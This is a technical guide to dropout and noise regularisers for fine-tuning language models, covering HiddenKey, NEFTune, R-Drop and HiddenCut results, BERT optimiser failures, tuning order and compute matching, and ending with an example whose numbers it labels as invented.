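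HiddenKey also helped generative models. On a task of turning facts about restaurants into sentences, it raised GPT-2 Medium from 68.50 to 69.76 BLEU and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 66.71 to 69.02. But Llama 2 scored below the much smaller GPT-2 Medium both with and without HiddenKey, so its training settings may have been poor for the task. Better settings might have reduced Llama 2's gain from HiddenKey.

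Their test on unfamiliar subjects used WebNLG, in which a model turns structured facts into text. Some test examples come from categories in the training data, and others from new categories. The table gives BLEU scores for GPT-2 Medium.

| Method | Familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 64.20 | 27.70 |
| LoRA | 62.30 | 45.53 |
| LoRA with HiddenCut | 62.43 | 46.11 |
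| LoRA with DropKey | 62.47 | 46.39 |
| LoRA with HiddenKey | 62.49 | 46.48 |

All three dropout methods gained more on new categories (0.6 to 1.0 points) than on familiar ones (0.1 to 0.2). For HiddenCut and HiddenKey, the gain on new categories exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. One would expect this pattern from a method that improves robustness, though new categories of facts in the same format are a mild distribution shift.

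The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning mattered far more. LoRA scored 1.9 points lower than full fine-tuning on familiar categories but 17.8 points higher on new ones. The full fine-tuning scores probably come from earlier work with different settings, so the exact gap is uncertain. Even so, the result fits the idea that preserving pretrained features helps with new subjects, and it suggests choosing how much of the model to train before tuning a drop rate.

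### NEFTune: noise on the embeddings

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, add random noise to the word vectors during instruction tuning and delete nothing. For a text of L tokens with d numbers per vector, the model receives

X′ = X + (α / √(Ld)) · ε

where each entry of ε is a random number between −1 and 1. With 100 tokens, 4,096 numbers per vector and an α of 5, the noise changes each entry by at most 0.008. When Jain and colleagues added noise at the levels they used in training to 5,200 Alpaca examples, every token's vector remained closest to its original word. The intended answer should therefore still fit the prompt.

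*Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024), which adapts models to clinical tasks, also found that an α of 5 worked best. But it prints the formula with α inside the square root, which would make the noise less than half as strong at that setting. Anyone copying the value should check which formula the code uses.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on four instruction datasets. They scored the models with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won and the average answer length in characters.

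| Training data | Wins, plain | Wins, noise | Length, plain | Length, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8 | 64.7 | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3 | 79.6 | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7 | 76.3 | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0 | 70.6 | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The noise made every model write longer answers, which judges tend to prefer. To test whether length explains the gain, Jain and colleagues asked a Llama 1 model trained on Alpaca without noise for long, comprehensive answers. Its score rose from 32.4 to 48.0 per cent, compared with 62.0 for the model trained with noise. But its answers averaged 621 characters, against 1,058 with noise. When they forced it to keep writing, its answers averaged 1,111 characters and scored 38.6 per cent, though a model that cannot stop is likely to write poor text. Length therefore explains a good part of the gain, but probably not all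 of it.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When GPT-4 compared two Llama 2 models trained on Alpaca, it preferred the one trained with noise 92.8 per cent of the time. The researchers themselves judged 140 pairs in random order and, excluding ties, preferred it 74.6 per cent of the time. They also chose the noise level using AlpacaEval scores from ChatGPT, which slightly favours the noisy models.

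Noise helped less with QLoRA. With ChatGPT as the judge, it raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on Alpaca from 48.3 to 62.6 per cent when all weights were trainable, but only from 26.7 to 31.4 per cent with QLoRA. The QLoRA run made one pass over the data instead of three, so there may have been less overfitting to prevent.

Other measurements support the idea that noise reduces overfitting. The model trained with noise fitted Alpaca less closely and copied fewer of its phrases, but had a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, which it hadn't trained on. Its scores on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness were about the same as with plain tuning. In one comparison, random noise scored 67.5 per cent and FreeLB's adversarial noise scored 63.5 per cent. FreeLB's advantage on encoder tasks may therefore not extend to the quality of a chatbot's answers.

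### Reworded prompts, safety and later training

Kumar and Mishra attribute sensitivity to wording partly to overfitting on the instruction formats used in training. Jain and colleagues suspect that noise reduces this kind of overfitting. It is therefore plausible that NEFTune or dropout would make a model's answers more consistent when prompts are reworded, but neither the NEFTune experiments nor the LoRA studies above test this.

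There is some evidence on memorisation, which matters when the training data are private. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) varied LoRA's rank, scaling constant and drop rate in Llama 3.1 8B, trained on medical conversations, and measured how closely the model's output resembled the training text under extraction attacks. The paper recommends a moderate scaling constant and drop rate to balance usefulness against leakage. *FedLoDrop* (2025) applies Lin and colleagues' row-and-column dropout where several devices train a shared model.

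The effect on safety is more worrying. Jain and colleagues further tuned Llama-2-Chat, which had already been trained with human feedback to avoid harmful replies. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 71.4 to 74.4 per cent with plain tuning and to 81.7 per cent with noise. They warn that the further tuning may have weakened its ability to avoid toxic output, but they didn't rigorously test toxicity or refusals. Stable knowledge scores can't replace such a test, because a model can retain factual knowledge while becoming more likely to produce harmful replies. Anyone who applies these methods to a chat model should compare its refusals before and after tuning.

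None of the experiments above uses dropout during preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, or during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates. Results from instruction tuning may not carry over to these methods, so a dropout rate that worked there needs to be tested again. Many of these methods compare the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to the same answer, and dropout changes those probabilities even when the weights stay the same. If a dropout mask lowers the log probability of each token by 0.01 on average, a 200-token answer becomes about seven times less likely. The training signal could then reflect the mask more than the quality of the answer.

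## Tuning a regulariser and finding out what went wrong

Tuning should start with a baseline fine-tuned without the regulariser. If the baseline is badly trained, almost any change can appear to improve it, and several studies from 2020 found that BERT's standard settings often train it badly on small datasets. Once the baseline is sound, most problems with a regulariser show up in the training loss, in certain groups of errors, or in how much results vary between seeds.

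### Failed runs and undertrained baselines

A fine-tuning run has failed if the finished model is no more accurate than one that always gives the most common label. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-large on RTE with 50 seeds. Of these runs, 48 per cent scored below 55 per cent, which is close to guessing. They traced most of these failures to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

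BERT's optimiser is a version of Adam, which keeps running averages of each gradient and its square. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the early steps. Standard Adam corrects for this, but the original BERT code doesn't. With the usual settings, leaving out the correction multiplies the update at step t by

(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

This factor is 6.5 at step 10, 3.2 at step 100 and 2.2 at step 235. Three epochs (passes over the training data) on RTE end at about step 235, so every update in the run is more than twice as large as intended. Three epochs on MNLI take about 37,000 steps, and the factor is close to 1 for nearly all of them, so the correction makes no difference on MNLI.

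Training for too few steps also causes failures. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) trained BERT-large on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Many runs failed when training lasted three epochs. When they trained for as many steps as the full dataset would take, no runs failed on two of the datasets and one of 25 failed on the third.

The longer recipe recommended for small datasets uses Adam with bias correction, a peak learning rate of 0.00002 and 20 epochs. The table gives development-set scores averaged over 25 seeds.

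| BERT-large | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default recipe, 3 epochs | 50.9 | 84.0 | 45.6 |
| Mixout | 65.3 | 87.8 | 51.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning, longer recipe | 67.3 | 90.3 | 62.1 |

Mixout gains 14.4 points on RTE over the default recipe but scores two points below the longer recipe. The comparison may be unfair, since Mixout might also benefit from the longer recipe. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods with the corrected optimiser and searches of similar size. Mixout helped inconsistently, and pulling weights towards their pretrained values changed scores on four small tasks by at most 0.4 points.

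Their own method, which resets the top layers of BERT to random weights before fine-tuning, shows the same effect. With 1,000 MNLI examples and three epochs, it raised accuracy from 52.2 to 66.4 per cent. With a longer, tuned training time, plain fine-tuning reached 67.5 per cent and their method 68.8, so the gain shrank from 14.2 points to 1.3.

The same problem could affect R-Drop. Liang and colleagues' published GLUE settings amount to about ten epochs per task, so a baseline trained for three epochs would get less than a third as many updates.

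More training can make results worse. Plain fine-tuning's score on the full CoLA dataset fell from 63.0 to 62.4 with more training, and Kim and colleagues' sentiment model also got worse. Failed runs are less of a concern with some models. Mosbach and colleagues saw none with BERT-base, and RoBERTa-large was fairly stable even without the correction.

### The order of tuning

1. Tune the learning rate and number of epochs for plain fine-tuning, using several seeds. Check that the optimiser includes the correction and that no runs fail.
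2. Keep the default dropout rate. Raising it is a form of regularisation in itself. If it has to change, change it for the baseline too and report the new rate.
3. Add the regulariser at its published drop rate and leave everything else as it was.
4. Try half and double that rate, then adjust any loss weights, changing one setting at a time.
5. Try a slightly higher and a slightly lower learning rate, because the added noise may have changed the best value.
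6. Train the final version and the baseline with fresh seeds, and only then use the test sets.

Changing one setting at a time takes seven combinations instead of 27 when there are three settings with three values each. This can miss values that only work well together, but a finer search often improves results little. For example, Chen and colleagues got MNLI scores between 88.07 and 88.23 with HiddenCut at every cut ratio they tried from 0.05 to 0.3, and the score fell to 87.64 at 0.4.

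R-Drop's α needs more care because it had a much larger effect on MNLI. The underlying dropout rate seems to matter less. In translation, Liang and colleagues tried all 15 pairings of five dropout rates for the two passes. Using the usual rate of 0.3 for both passes worked best, and results were similar for rates from 0.3 to 0.5.

### Matching computation

The backward pass of a training step takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass. The table gives approximate times for steps with the same number of original examples.

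| Method | Starting point | Forward and backward passes per example | Cost compared with plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Default dropout | 1 of each | 1 |
| Word dropout | Drop rate 0.1 | 1 of each | 1 |
| DropHead | Drop rate 0.1 | 1 of each | 1 |
| LayerDrop | Drop rate 0.1 | 1 of each, through 90% of layers on average | 0.9 |
| HiddenCut, one cut pass | Cut ratio 0.1, selection ratio 0.4, both loss weights 1 | 2 of each | 2 |
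| R-Drop | α of 0.5 or 1 | 2 of each | 2 |

The starting points for HiddenCut and R-Drop are the published ones. The DropHead rate is cautious, at half of what Zhou and colleagues used for translation. Word dropout takes twice as much compute if it also uses a full pass and a consistency loss.

R-Drop uses twice as much compute per step, so ten epochs of it should be compared with a 20-epoch baseline whose learning-rate schedule spans all 20 epochs. Continuing a finished ten-epoch run isn't equivalent, because its learning rate has usually fallen to zero. It is also worth training a ten-epoch baseline and using whichever of the two does better on development data. The compute used to search for settings counts too, and nine R-Drop runs use as much as 18 plain runs of the same length. Timing a few hundred steps of each method will show any overhead missing from the table.

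Two passes also need more memory. If the doubled batch doesn't fit, the code can process it in two halves and add up the gradients before updating the weights. Both copies of an example must be in the same half so that the loss can compare them. Applying R-Drop only on some steps is a poor way to save time. When Liang and colleagues applied it every second, fifth or tenth step, the translation models learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and scores got worse as the interval grew.

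### Signs of common failures

| Problem | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Failed run | Training loss hardly moves from its starting level | Correct the optimiser, lower the learning rate or train longer |
| Too much noise | Training loss falls but stays well above the baseline's | Halve the drop rate or the consistency weight |
| Deleted evidence | More errors than the baseline on negated or short texts | Lower the drop rate or protect words such as "not" |
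| Gain comes from the consistency loss alone | The gain survives when the cut is removed | Leave out the cut |
| Lucky seed | One run is far above the others, or the gain shrinks with fresh seeds | Compare averages over more seeds |
| Better in-distribution accuracy but worse shift accuracy | Scores on the two development sets move in opposite directions | Reduce the regularisation or return to plain fine-tuning |

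In a failed run with two equally common labels, the training loss stays near ln 2, or 0.69, which is the loss from guessing. Mosbach and colleagues also found that almost no gradient reached the lower layers in these runs, while the top layers kept changing. With too much noise, the model learns, but not enough. Noise raises the loss during training anyway, so it is fairer to compare the model with the baseline on a fixed sample of training texts, with all dropout and cuts switched off. If the model's loss on that sample is as low as the baseline's, excessive noise probably isn't the problem.

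Average accuracy can hide the effects of deleted evidence. If a tenth of the reviews contain a negation, a five-point drop in accuracy on those reviews lowers overall accuracy by only half a point. Separate scores for reviews with negations and for texts of fewer than ten words make such losses visible.

HiddenCut's cut adds nothing if a model trained with two full passes and the same consistency loss does just as well.

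Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) show in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* how much a lucky seed can raise a score. They fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the seeds. Their best RTE run scored 77.3, while earlier papers had reported about 70 for the same model. Their best CoLA run scored 67.6, nearly matching the 68.0 reported for RoBERTa. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.3 points on SST-2, but it was 6.9 on RTE and 10.1 on CoLA, partly because some runs failed.

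Some seeds were consistently better than others, so using the same seeds for the baseline and the regulariser reduces the effect of luck on the comparison. Picking the best seed is reasonable when the aim is to get one good model. Dodge and colleagues found that failing runs could often be recognised during the first epoch. On MRPC, starting 41 runs and continuing only the best 11 after 30 per cent of training takes as much compute as 20 complete runs. When comparing methods, though, the baseline and the regulariser need the same selection procedure. Even for a single model, too many attempts can backfire, because the best run may just suit the validation set. Zhang and colleagues suggest making five or ten attempts.

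Published scores may not be repeatable either. Liu and colleagues reran another regulariser with its original code and settings, and some of their results were lower than the original paper's. The baseline and the regulariser should therefore both be trained afresh on the same setup.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team at a travel website has 8,000 labelled hotel reviews and wants to classify restaurant reviews. The team compares plain fine-tuning of BERT-large with R-Drop and HiddenCut on three test sets: 2,000 hotel reviews, 10,000 restaurant reviews and 1,000 hotel reviews with small edits that reverse the sentiment. It also has separate hotel and restaurant reviews for development.

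Before training, the team decides to adopt a regulariser only if it raises the score on restaurant reviews by at least one point and by more than two standard errors. It must also lose no more than one point on either of the other sets.

The team's first baseline uses old code without the optimiser correction and trains for three epochs. One of its five runs fails. After the team fixes the optimiser and retunes the baseline, 20 epochs work best, which takes about as much compute as ten epochs with either regulariser.

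At a cut ratio of 0.1, the HiddenCut model makes more errors than the baseline on short, negated reviews in the development set. Halving the ratio to 0.05 removes the difference. The team then trains every final version with the same five new seeds. The table gives accuracy on the restaurant test set and includes the first baseline for comparison.

| Run | First baseline | Tuned baseline | R-Drop | HiddenCut |
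|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 88.3 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 88.6 |
| 4 | 85.2 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| 5 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| Average | 78.1 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 88.2 |

HiddenCut seems to gain 10.1 points over the first baseline. The gain is about three points without the failed run, and 1.3 points over the tuned baseline.

The five differences between HiddenCut and the tuned baseline are 1.3, 1.7, 1.0, 1.6 and 0.9 points, for a mean gain of 1.3. Their standard deviation is 0.35, so the standard error from training is 0.35 / √5, or 0.16. The limited number of test reviews adds a standard error of about 0.24, if the two models differ in correctness on 6 per cent of the reviews. The combined standard error is √(0.16² + 0.24²), or 0.29 points, so the mean gain is about 4.5 standard errors.

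| Average accuracy | Hotel reviews | Restaurant reviews | Edited hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 93.1 | 86.9 | 81.0 |
| R-Drop | 93.6 | 87.0 | 80.6 |
| HiddenCut | 93.3 | 88.2 | 80.7 |

HiddenCut meets all the conditions, so the team adopts it. If the team had chosen by accuracy on hotel reviews, it would have picked R-Drop, which is hardly better than the baseline on restaurant reviews. R-Drop gains so little there despite using two full passes and a similar consistency loss, so HiddenCut's gain probably comes from the cut. A run with HiddenCut's exact loss and no cut would test this properly.

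Suppose HiddenCut's five restaurant scores had been 87.6, 85.9, 87.9, 86.4 and 87.7. The average would be 87.1, only 0.2 points above the tuned baseline, and that gap is less than one standard error. If the team had kept its first baseline, it would have credited HiddenCut with a gain of nine points. Plain fine-tuning would be the better choice here, because it does about as well and has fewer settings to retune when the data change. The team might gain more by labelling some restaurant reviews and adding them to the training data.
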